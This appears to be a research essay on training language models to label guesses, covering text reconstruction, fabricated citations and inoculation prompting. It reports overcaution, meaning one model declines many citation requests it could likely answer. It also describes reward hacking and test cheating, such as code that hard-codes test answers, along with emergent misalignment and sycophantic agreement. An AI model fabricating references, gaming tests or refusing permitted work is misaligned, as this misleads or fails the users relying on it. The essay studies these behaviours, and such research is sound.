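Here, a good reconstruction reaches the right answer, whether or not it resembles what Opus wrote. A user who wants the answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, but has little use for labels showing which sentences differ from Opus's. Similarity to the original matters much more for the lost email, because the user is trying to recover what Dana told her.

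### Do models refuse to reconstruct texts?

There is no known published case of a model refusing to reconstruct a compressed text on the grounds that doing so would be dishonest. The evidence for this kind of refusal is informal, and no one has measured how often it happens. Zou and colleagues mention one refused reconstruction, in which a safety filter blocked a three-word skeleton. The models that judged the facts produced eight more safety refusals.

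This suggests that current systems can often do the task without special training, at least when a researcher gives them a direct instruction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chats, where a user may describe the problem loosely and stress that the original is lost. Zou and colleagues designed their study to measure reconstruction quality, so they may also have missed refusals. They retried outputs of the wrong length, which might have replaced a short refusal with a reconstruction. To measure how often models refuse, researchers would need to give them the same skeletons with differently worded requests and record the first response to each.

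### Does an unlabeled reconstruction deceive?

One reason to think a reconstruction doesn't need labels is that the user asked for it and knows the model lacks the original. This makes the text closer to a performative assertion than a sincere one. If she supplied the skeleton, she can compare it with the reconstruction to find what the model added. Labels would also make the text harder to read. Rinberg and colleagues point out that most text interfaces need to return only a useful response, not a particular sequence of words.

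However, a user who knows that a reconstruction contains guesses still doesn't know where they are. She could find them by comparing the two texts, but that would be tedious for thirty pages instead of three sentences, and it wouldn't show her which additions were well supported.

The text may also reach people who never asked for a reconstruction. Zou and colleagues consider using the method for an AI agent's memory, where a program stores skeletons of past conversations and a model expands them later. Whoever reads the expanded text has no original to compare it with, and may take an invented figure as a record of what a user said or agreed to. Zou and colleagues recommend using only mild compression here, storing names, quantities and commitments in full, and labeling the result as reconstructed. The label would apply to the whole text, so it would keep readers from mistaking the reconstruction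 for the original but wouldn't show which details are doubtful.

The objection is therefore weak when the person who asked has the skeleton and can check it easily, and much stronger when someone else receives only the finished text. A model usually can't tell who will read a reconstruction, so it should label specific guesses by default and give an unlabeled copy to a user who asks for one.

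## Fabricated citations

Citations are a harder test of comply-and-label training than a lost email, because a plausible version of an email can be enough, while a cited paper has to exist.

Fabricated citations are also easier to grade than guesses about why Dana's event moved, which no database records. As Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, publishers' databases record a correct value for every part of a reference, so a program can check each one.

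A reader can't make that check by eye, because an invented reference has the same form as a real one. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models to support 144 claims with references from memory. When the prompt also required papers from a particular span of years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a real paper fell from 38% to 12%, yet only 1.5% had a date outside the span. A classifier can find some clues in the text of a reference, though few readers run one on a bibliography. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained one on that text alone, and it ranked an invented reference as more suspect than a real one about 83% of the time, even for models it had not trained on.

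Labels on references are also easy to lose, because people ask for references in order to copy them. A bibliography entry has fields for the author, title and year, but none for marking the reference as a guess. Later authors may copy the entry in turn, as Naser warns, without seeing the conversation that produced it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, mention a published surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

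### What happens when a prompt asks for sources

For the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The study's 900 questions covered US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third were about well-known works, a third about obscure but real works, and a third about works that did not exist.

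Twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) answered every question. They came from three series of open-weight models, each with a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and three later stages of training. Each checkpoint saw four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a request for a long answer, which didn't mention sources
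- the question with an invitation to say so if the model wasn't certain that a source existed.

In the models with later training, asking for citations raised the share of responses containing a fabricated citation from 39.5% to 68.9%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to 47.1%, so length can't explain most of the increase. In the first three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 15.8% to 2.5%, but this doesn't show that they were more careful, because one of them cited a source in only 5.3% of its responses across all four prompts. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

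Naser's audit of ten commercial models also suggests that asking for sources triggers fabricated citations. A program found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to questions that didn't ask for sources. When the prompts did ask, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the citations failed verification, depending on the model. The failure rate was 74.1% when prompts asked for "recent and influential" references and 55.0% when they asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, probably because models have seen older, famous papers mentioned more often.

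Naboulsi tested the theory that models fabricate citations because training rewarded them for looking well sourced. The theory predicts that later training will increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. Fabrication rose steeply for all three kinds of work, but not especially for the obscure ones. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. The models may have been following an instruction that they couldn't fulfill honestly. The study never changed a reward during training, so it can't show that a reward caused the fabrication.

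Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. In 86% of pairs, it scored the response from a fully trained model higher than the one from the base model. When both responses had the same number of citations, that share fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that counts sources without checking them would therefore give higher scores to the models that fabricate more. In comply-and-label training, credit for completing a task shouldn't depend on how many references the response contains.

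### Inviting the model to admit uncertainty

The fourth prompt included the words "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The table shows the percentage of responses with a fabricated citation across all twelve checkpoints combined.

| Works the question concerned | Question alone | Invited to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.15 | 11.44 |
| Obscure but real | 29.38 | 8.17 |
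| Nonexistent | 55.02 | 13.93 |

These are large reductions for a single added sentence and no training. The figures pool base models with trained ones, which respond differently to prompts, but the trained models seem to have improved. The coefficients in Naboulsi's statistical model imply that the invitation cut the trained models' odds of fabricating by about 88% for obscure works and 91% for nonexistent ones.

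The models achieved this partly by citing less. The share of responses with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Subtracting the average fabrication rates shows that the share with citations but no fabrication also fell, from about 34% to about 21%. The invitation therefore appears to have suppressed some real references along with the invented ones. Among responses with citations, the share containing a fabrication fell from about a half to about a third, so the remaining citations were somewhat more reliable.

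The measurements are rough. A language model with web search judged most of the citations. In a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labeled by hand, it flagged 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it flagged really were fabricated. No second person checked the labels. The judge also changed partway through the work. In the first half it flagged 37% of citations as fabricated, and afterward about 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. One test suggested that the judge's reliability varied between prompts, with the difference coming from the prompt that invited uncertainty. Naboulsi distrusts that test because it depends on how much the judge searched, which depends on the citation. A fall from 55% to 14% is probably too large to be an artifact of the judge, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

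The main limitation for comply-and-label training is that the prompt asked the models to admit uncertainty "rather than guessing", so it tested a way to increase abstention, not labeled guesses. The scoring also did not account for labels, since an invented reference counted as fabricated regardless of any caution the model attached.

Another of Naboulsi's experiments gives some reason to think a model could learn to label doubtful references. The experiment trained a small classifier on the internal states of one 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations for some of the questions. On the other questions, the classifier rated a fabricated citation as more likely to be fabricated than a real one 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Teaching a model to use such signals might therefore require examples with citations, not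 just ordinary facts.

### What declining costs

Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it in full. The models, released between 2023 and May 2026, each fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of their responses. Only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often, in 52.1% and 14.9% of their responses respectively. Both responded that they couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information.

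Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but comparing it with two earlier Claude models suggests that its caution had a large downside. The ranges in the table follow from the other figures that Topaz and colleagues report.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated | Real paper with a working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | At most 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 3% | 13.0–22.4% | 77.6% |
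| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 3% | 13.0% | 76.6% |

Per 100 responses, Opus 4.8 produced at most 12 fewer fabricated references than Opus 4.6, but at least 40 fewer references to real papers. If Opus 4.8 knows the literature about as well as Opus 4.6, it could have named a real paper in many of the cases where it refused. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were fabricated, so its refusals weren't limited to questions it would have gotten wrong.

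This is the closest thing to a measurement of how often models refuse to give citations to avoid fabricating them, though some of the refusals may have been right. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published fabrication. A model that declined to supply "the missing reference" for one of those passages was strictly correct, even if a real paper could have filled the space. The researchers also didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so some of the 77.6% may have been useless to a writer.

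A model that tends to decline in one setting may not be careful in another. Claude Haiku 4.5, the second most cautious model here, had the highest fabrication rate of the ten models in Naser's audit.

### Labeling a reference field by field

A reference can be partly right, and some parts are wrong much more often than others. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models web search and asked them for references to 931 papers, supplying the title and at least one author. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Some of the faulty references described a different paper, with the author, title and venue all wrong together. A warning about the whole reference suits these, but not the others, which described the right paper with an isolated error.

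Author lists are often wrong in citations that are otherwise correct. In Topaz and colleagues' test, when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The models usually got the first author right and invented the others. A wrong name can also look like a tidier version of the right one. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a model that changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

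The riskiest field is the DOI, a permanent code that links to a publication. A model can't work out a DOI from the rest of a reference, and a person can't recognize a wrong one the way they would a wrong title. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 50 records in which a model left the DOI blank for 38 and supplied a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere, and four led to other publications. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, consider the second outcome the worst, because a working link to the wrong paper gives no sign of an error.

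Their system, a research assistant called Munin, has two features that a training set could copy. It lets the model identify a paper by title, so the model doesn't have to produce a DOI it lacks. It also marks a paper's authors as unknown when it can't find them, because a model may take an empty field to mean that the field doesn't apply.

The targets below apply these findings to a model that is fairly sure a paper exists but unsure of its details. They are an untested proposal.

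| Field | Target when the model is unsure |
|---|---|
| Title | Describe the subject in plain words, without quotation marks |
| First author | Give the name and label it as a guess |
| Other authors | "There may be coauthors, but I don't know their names." |
| Journal and year | Give a labeled guess or a range of years |
| Volume, pages and DOI | "Unknown" |

The fields are treated differently because a year that is off by one still helps someone search, while a DOI with one wrong digit is useless or misleading. The high accuracy for journals and years also applies only when the model has found the right paper. Topaz and colleagues found that when the title was real but the identifier failed, the journal was correct 67.7% of the time and the year 65.0%, so those fields need labels too.

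### One half-remembered paper, four responses

Suppose a user writes: "I half remember a paper about ferry passengers. They overestimated a delay when nobody told them the cause. I think the first author was Lindqvist, and it came out around 2016. Can you give me the reference?" The model has no search tool and recalls no such paper. (The paper, the names and the journal are invented for this example.)

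| Response | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give you a reference that I'm unable to verify." |
| Invented reference | "Lindqvist, M. and Arden, P. (2016). Unexplained delays and perceived waiting time among ferry passengers. *Journal of Coastal Transport*, 12(3), 201–215." A DOI follows. |
| Full reference labeled unverified | The same reference and DOI, under the line "Unverified: please check before citing." |
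| Partial description with search terms | "I don't recall this paper and can't confirm that it exists. I'd search for Lindqvist with 'perceived waiting time' or 'unexplained delay', from 2014 to 2018. Those phrases are my guess at the paper's wording. If that fails, drop the name, since Lindqvist may not be the first author. I don't know the title, journal or DOI." |

A training set should reward the partial description because it helps the user find the paper, and nothing in it could pass for a reference if she copied it. It also contains labeled guesses, since the search phrases are marked as guesses. Unlike an invented title, a bad search phrase wastes only a minute of her time, and she can tell it was bad when she runs the search.

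The full reference labeled unverified looks like what comply-and-label training would naturally produce, and a trainer could easily reward it by mistake. Its label is vague, but a more exact one wouldn't make the reference useful. If the model marked the coauthor, title, journal, volume, pages and DOI as invented, the answer would get full marks under the rubric for approximation requests, but the user would learn nothing new.

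The invented details could even set her back, because she may search for the exact title, find nothing, and conclude that the paper doesn't exist. The burst pipe in the lost email at least gives the draft a detail it needs to be readable, whereas the details of a reference are useful only if they lead to the paper.

For the same reason, a refusal should score higher than the labeled invention here. The refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't lead the user to search for a coauthor who never existed. The order from best to worst is the partial description, the refusal, the labeled invention and the unlabeled invention.

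The order changes if the model recalls the paper. If a user half remembers the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, the model should give its title, "Attention Is All You Need", and its first author, Vaswani. Giving only search terms would be needlessly evasive, so the training set needs examples where the model recalls the paper and examples where it doesn't.

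Models can still invent references when they leave out the DOI. When one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts told models not to claim access to memorized documents, the models supplied fewer DOIs, and more of their references fell into a group that the checking program could neither confirm nor reject. Of 35 references from that group checked by hand, 16 were fabricated. The penalty therefore has to cover the whole invented reference, because a model penalized only for wrong DOIs could keep inventing titles and drop the one field that makes them easy to check.

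### When the model can search

A model that searches before answering can still add errors when it writes up the result. Szeider asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find 104 computer science papers from descriptions, many as vague as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and compared three ways of finding them.

| Method | Reference fully correct | Wrong paper | Paper not found |
|---|---|---|---|
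| Web search | 28.2% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| Database search, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
| Database search, program copies the reference | 82.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

The last two rows differ mainly because the model often left out details when it wrote the reference itself. Rao and Callison-Burch report a similar benefit from database records. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3% when their models revised them against such records.

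Copying from a database removes invented fields, but with either database method about one result in six was still the wrong paper, because some descriptions fitted several papers. A label is therefore still useful, but it should apply to the match rather than the fields: "This paper fits your description, but I can't tell whether it's the one you read." If the user copies the reference without that sentence, the reference is still to a real paper.

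### The case against labeling invented references at all

Some readers will object that no label can make an invented reference acceptable. A reference is a claim that a source exists and can be looked up. If the source doesn't exist, the claim is false, and adding "unverified" only leaves the user to find that out. The user may be a student who doesn't know how to check, or an author with forty more references to check before a deadline. A firm rule against writing references that the model can't confirm would also be easier to teach and audit than a system of labels.

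Most of this objection is right for complete references, and it is stronger because labels can be lost in copying. In the earlier scoring variant, a wrong answer loses 1 point with a label and 4 without. If a third of users copy the reference but not the label, a labeled wrong reference loses 2 points on average. A labeled right reference also gains a little, because a right answer scores higher without a label. On balance, the model should be at least 75% sure before it gives a labeled reference instead of declining, up from 67%. A reference that the model has assembled from likely-sounding parts is far less likely than that to be right.

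The objection goes too far if it rules out every reference the model hasn't looked up. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses from memory, and a ban would have blocked all of those. Someone with access to a library catalog can check a remembered title in seconds, so "I think this is the paper, but I'm not sure of the coauthors" is more useful to them than no reference.

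The trainer therefore needs a way to separate papers the model remembers from those it invents, and one possible test is whether a citation recurs across runs or models. Naser found that 88.9% of the works a model cited in at least two of three runs were real, as were 95.6% of those cited by at least three different models. A trainer could use a full reference as the target only for papers that pass this kind of test and also appear in a database, and use the partial description for the rest. The database check is needed because a model can repeat an invented citation.

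The partial description improves on a refusal only if the model adds something to what the user said, such as the specialist term for an idea she described in everyday language. Szeider's results suggest that a vague description is often enough to find a paper in a good database, so better search terms should help.

A trainer can measure that value directly. The trainer would write a vague description of a real paper and ask the model for help finding it. A program would run the search the model suggested and reward the response if the paper appeared among the first ten results. It would penalize any title or identifier that the model presented as real but that matched no record. Refusing or repeating the description would earn little, so the model would have to improve on the description to score well.

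Some of the descriptions should be of papers that don't exist, as in a third of Naboulsi's questions. A user may half-remember a paper that another chatbot made up, which no search will find. The response should then include a warning that the paper may not be real. Without these examples, a model trained to help people find papers could learn to treat every described paper as real.

A model can supply fake references, like other openly invented content, to someone who wants them, for example to test bibliography software. These references could still end up somewhere else, so the label should be part of each one, with an author called "Example" and a title that begins "Placeholder".

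## Whether labeled guessing spreads to unlabeled guessing

The contrastive set is meant to teach the model to guess only when the user wants an approximation, and to say that it is guessing. But the model might instead learn mainly that guessing is acceptable, and drop the label in other settings. Someone who asked when a library opened would then get an invented year stated as fact, where the model used to reply "I don't know."

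The closest direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' video study. Training to guess also increased guessing when the video contained no clue, and most of these guesses were labeled. But the test prompt explicitly allowed guessing, unlike an ordinary factual question.

### Requesting a behavior so that it doesn't spread

Inoculation prompting gives some reason to expect that labeled guessing won't spread to unlabeled guessing. Two research teams described the technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. It is meant for training data that teach something unwanted along with something useful. The trainer leaves the responses unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior. When the model is later used without that instruction, it shows the behavior much less than it would after ordinary training on the same responses.

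Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school math problems that had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, though it still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half carried the prompt. This model reliably answered in French. This mix of training data resembles a contrastive set, where only some of the requests ask for a guess.

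The technique also reduces a more serious side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this for three datasets. The instruction had to describe the behavior. With the insecure code dataset, neither a meaningless string of characters nor a neutral sentence about writing code reduced the misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad responses less surprising, so the model can learn them with less change to its general habits.

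Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on smaller models in four settings: code that cheats on its tests, restaurant ratings tied to an irrelevant feature, agreement with whatever the user claims, and toxic replies. In the coding setting, they trained Qwen 2 7B only on solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before.

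In the agreement test, the inoculation's effect depended heavily on its wording. The training examples praised users for correct math solutions, and the model learned to agree with users whose solutions were wrong. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. In comply-and-label training, "Reconstruct this email" may therefore protect less than "Reconstruct this email, filling the gaps with plausible guesses", because the longer request describes the behavior that shouldn't spread.

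### How much of the training transfers

Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple model of when inoculation works. It compares how strongly a model shows a behavior under two kinds of prompt, a neutral one and one that requests the behavior. The transfer factor is

*k* = (change under the neutral prompt) / (change under the requesting prompt)

If *k* is 1, training with the request changes the model just as much when the request is absent. If *k* is 0, none of the change carries over. Suppose training brings the behavior up to the level in the training data, *T\**, and the request alone already produced a level of *T*₀ before training. Then

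change under the neutral prompt = *k* × (*T\** − *T*₀)

If the request already produces as much of the behavior as the data contain, training has nothing left to teach, and nothing spreads.

In this invented example, a model guesses on 5% of the factual questions it can't answer before training. It is then trained on data in which 90% of the responses to approximation requests contain guesses. The table shows the predicted rate of guessing on those factual questions after training.

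| Guessing on approximation requests before training | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| 10% | 85% | 45% | 13% |

The bottom row shows the kind of model that comply-and-label training is meant for, one that refuses even when the user asks for an approximation. By this formula, the request protects such a model least, because nearly all of the guessing is new to it. Only a low *k* would protect it. Wichers and colleagues measured *k* for GPT-4.1 mini, using eight traits and four combinations of training data and inoculation prompt, and found that it was consistently close to 1.

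I would treat that as a warning, though, and not as a forecast.

The traits were stylistic, such as playfulness and brevity, and the training data had no examples under the neutral prompt. A contrastive set has many such examples, and each one directly trains the model to decline factual questions it can't answer. The formula also failed in one of the four settings. None of the prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, so under the formula they should have given no protection, but they still reduced cheating afterward.

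The formula suggests a quick check. Before training, a trainer can measure how often each wording of an approximation request gets the refusing model to guess, then use the most effective wordings in the training set. In the cases where prompts elicited the unwanted behavior, the correlation between how strongly they elicited it and how well they later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

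### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Later work found that inoculation often hides a behavior without removing it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction in every prompt. The trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction restored. The models may partly have been obeying the instruction, since it asks for malice, but less direct prompts also raised the rate. Tan and colleagues had already found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in a model trained on insecure code.

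*Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains this by noting that training can change both a model's general tendencies and its habits in particular contexts. Inoculation reduces the change in general tendencies but doesn't necessarily erase the habits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) looked for prompts that bring back an unwanted trait without requesting it, and found them more often after inoculation prompting than after any of three versions of an alternative method.

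In comply-and-label training, the model may start guessing again when a user asks for an approximation, and that is fine because the user wants a guess. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy that would be unsuitable here, because it trains the model to respond as usual even when the inoculation prompt returns. The model would go back to refusing requests for approximations.

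The risk is that the model will make unlabeled guesses when factual questions resemble the training context. Kwon and colleagues found that the internal state a prompt produced in the model predicted whether it would revive a behavior better than the prompt's wording did. The rank correlation was 0.89 for similarity between that state and the average state during training, and 0.67 for similarity of wording. "What exactly did the email say?" may follow the same five notes and a draft that the model has just written, so it could well put the model in a state close to that of a reconstruction, while a question about a stranger's birthplace probably wouldn't. Both the training set and any test should therefore include factual questions asked in the middle of a reconstruction.

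Replacing ordinary words with a special signal doesn't obviously help. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing the token as marking contexts where unsafe behavior was permitted. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, a 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents. However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, and the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar to the training ones also brought back the risky advice without the token.

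Both October 2025 papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, but the effect seems to extend to reinforcement learning. According to *Conditional misalignment*, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement learning setting, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. O'Brien and colleagues also report a reduction under reinforcement learning with their token.

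### A signal in the response

Inoculation is an imperfect analogy for comply-and-label training. Inoculation puts its signal in the prompt, where the trainer writes it and can remove it. Comply-and-label training has two signals, the request and the label, and the model has to write the label itself. None of these experiments shows whether a signal in the response keeps a behavior from spreading the way a signal in the prompt does.

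The position of the label may matter. A model learns to predict a response piece by piece, so when the label comes first,

P(label and guess | request) = P(label | request) × P(guess | request and label)

If Tan and colleagues are right about surprise, labels that come before guesses should do more than notes at the end to keep guessing from spreading to unlabeled answers. In "My guess is that a pipe burst", the words "My guess is" are part of the context for predicting the rest, and they could make the guess less surprising, as an inoculation prompt would. If the label is in a note beneath the draft, the model learns to write the guess before any label has appeared, so only the user's request can make it less surprising. A trainer could test this by moving the same labels from one position to the other.

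### Training on unfamiliar facts

The argument for expecting guessing to spread is based on older experiments. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, on factual questions with correct answers. They varied how many of the facts were unknown to the model, counting a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer across ten different prompts and repeated sampling.

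The model learned unknown facts slowly, and training did little harm if it stopped before the model had learned most of them. With longer training, the model got worse at questions it could previously answer. When all of the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on the facts it had known best was 95.6% after a short run and 55.8% after a long one. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to these results. It implies that when half of the training set is unknown facts, learning all of those facts lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The drop is about 1.5 points on types of question that never appeared in training. Training a model on unknown facts about places can therefore make it slightly worse at questions about who founded a company, which suggests that it learns to produce answers without a basis.

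Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" seemed to prevent accuracy from falling with longer training. Without the replacements, when half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% after a short run to 38.8% after a long one. With them, the model declined to answer over 40% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 61.8% after both runs.

A labeled guess falls between these two targets. "Perhaps 20 metres" contains a number with no basis, like an unknown fact, and an admission of uncertainty, like "I don't know". No known experiment shows which part would affect the model more. The model could also repeat the number itself in unrelated answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers became much more likely even in irrelevant contexts. If a training set gave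 many invented towers a height of 20 metres, the model might start giving that height to real ones.

Training on the model's own guesses should reduce both risks, because they add no new content. For longer texts, training on responses that a model wrote and judged to be true has often produced more factual models than training on correct reference texts. FLAME relied on a similar idea, although it failed for the small model that Becker and colleagues tested. The model can judge "I'm guessing about 20 metres" to be true even though it doesn't judge the guess itself to be true, because it is in fact guessing. Without the label, the model would be trained to make a claim it has no grounds for.

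Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give a more hopeful account in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that when a model can't learn the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, it learns the kind of response such questions usually get, and later gives that kind of response to other unfamiliar questions. In one test with Llama 2 7B, the correct answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice training questions were split evenly between B and C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the same split.

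They then trained three versions of the model on trivia:

| Targets in training | Response to unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned at random | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained on them if doing so scored 0.

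If this account holds for labels, the model should reproduce the whole target, including the label, for unfamiliar content. The main danger would be answering factual questions with too many labeled guesses. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 unfamiliar training examples have labeled guesses as targets and 1,000 have "I don't know". A model that ignored the type of request would give a labeled guess to about two thirds of unfamiliar questions, whether or not the user wanted one. The random version also shows why the labels must depend on what the model knows. If a trainer labeled known and unknown content alike, training would not teach the model to connect labels with uncertainty.

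Both 2024 studies used small or early models and short factual answers for their main results. They show that training on unfamiliar content can affect a model's answers to other questions, but the size of the effect in a current model is uncertain.

### Where labels would fail to appear

A model can label a doubtful answer only if something in its processing distinguishes that answer from a sound one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that some false answers are much easier to distinguish than others. If a model has learned almost nothing about an obscure person, it may give a birthplace with little connection to her, which they call an unassociated hallucination. An associated hallucination draws on something the model has learned, as when it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name.

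To tell the two apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse one type of error while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The table shows how often the model refused new questions of each kind.

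| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | – |

Refusal transferred well from one unassociated error to another, but the same model refused associated errors no more often than correct answers. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped, apparently because they look much like correct recall inside the model.

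Labels would probably miss the same kind of error. For the most popular subjects, Llama-3-8B's answers were 52% correct, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. If a model labeled these answers at the rates in the first row of the table, it would leave about 16 errors per 100 questions unlabeled. About 10 of those would be associated errors, although associated errors make up less than a third of all errors. The model would also needlessly label about 15 correct answers. Labels would be missing most often from mistakes about well-known people and places, which readers have little reason to suspect. Guo and colleagues' marker also caught a smaller share of errors on some datasets than on others.

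This matters less for the lost email than for estimates from memory, because the model can check each detail of the email against the notes. A training set that uses only obscure or invented subjects, such as the Harwick clock tower, would teach the model to label only the errors that are easiest to recognize. Cheang and colleagues trained on the two types of error separately, so training on a mixture might work somewhat better.

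### A test with three arms

To find out whether guessing spreads, a researcher would need a model that refuses many approximation requests, which Zhang and colleagues' study lacked. The researcher would then train three copies of it further on the same prompts for the same number of steps, varying only the target responses to approximation requests.

| Arm | Target for approximation requests | Target for factual requests |
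|---|---|---|
| Refusal baseline | A refusal | The answer if known, otherwise "I don't know" |
| Comply-and-label | A draft or estimate with its guesses labeled | The same |
| Compliance without labels | The same draft or estimate with the labels removed | The same |

The third arm separates the effect of the labels from the effect of complying. Without it, a good result for comply-and-label training could come entirely from the factual examples, and a bad one could come from any training that encourages guessing. The three invented results below show how the comparison would work. Each figure is the share of factual questions that get an unlabeled false answer.

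| Refusal baseline | Comply-and-label | Compliance without labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | Labels keep guessing from spreading |
| 10% | 18% | 18% | Guessing spreads, and the labels don't stop it |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The requests and factual examples contain guessing without help from labels |

All three arms would answer ordinary factual questions with no invitation to guess. The prompt shouldn't mention uncertainty, offer "I don't know" as an option or ask for labels, since any of these could prompt the caution that the test is meant to detect. The questions should cover popular and obscure subjects, and some should have no answer, such as the height of a tower that doesn't exist. A separate set of factual questions should come after notes or a finished draft, where inoculation research suggests guessing is most likely to return.

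### Counting unlabeled fabrication

The main measure should be the unlabeled fabrication rate:

unlabeled fabrication rate = (false answers without a label) / (all questions asked)

A false answer with only a vague hedge counts as unlabeled. The count includes honest mistakes, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because a grader can't reliably tell them from made-up answers. All the arms start from the same model and should make roughly the same honest mistakes, so a difference between arms would mostly reflect a change in guessing.

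Dividing by all questions matters because the arms will answer different numbers of them. Suppose two arms answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Refusal baseline | Comply-and-label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no label | 300 | 480 |
| False, no label | 100 | 120 |
| Correct, labeled as a guess | 0 | 30 |
| False, labeled as a guess | 0 | 70 |
| Declined | 600 | 300 |
| False share of unlabeled answers | 25% | 20% |
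| Unlabeled fabrication rate | 10% | 12% |

The comply-and-label model stated 20 more falsehoods as fact, although it looks more reliable when judged only by its unlabeled answers. Some users might accept that in exchange for 180 more correct answers, and the researcher should report every row so that readers can decide. The extra falsehoods would still contradict the claim that comply-and-label training doesn't increase unlabeled fabrication.

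### How many questions the test needs

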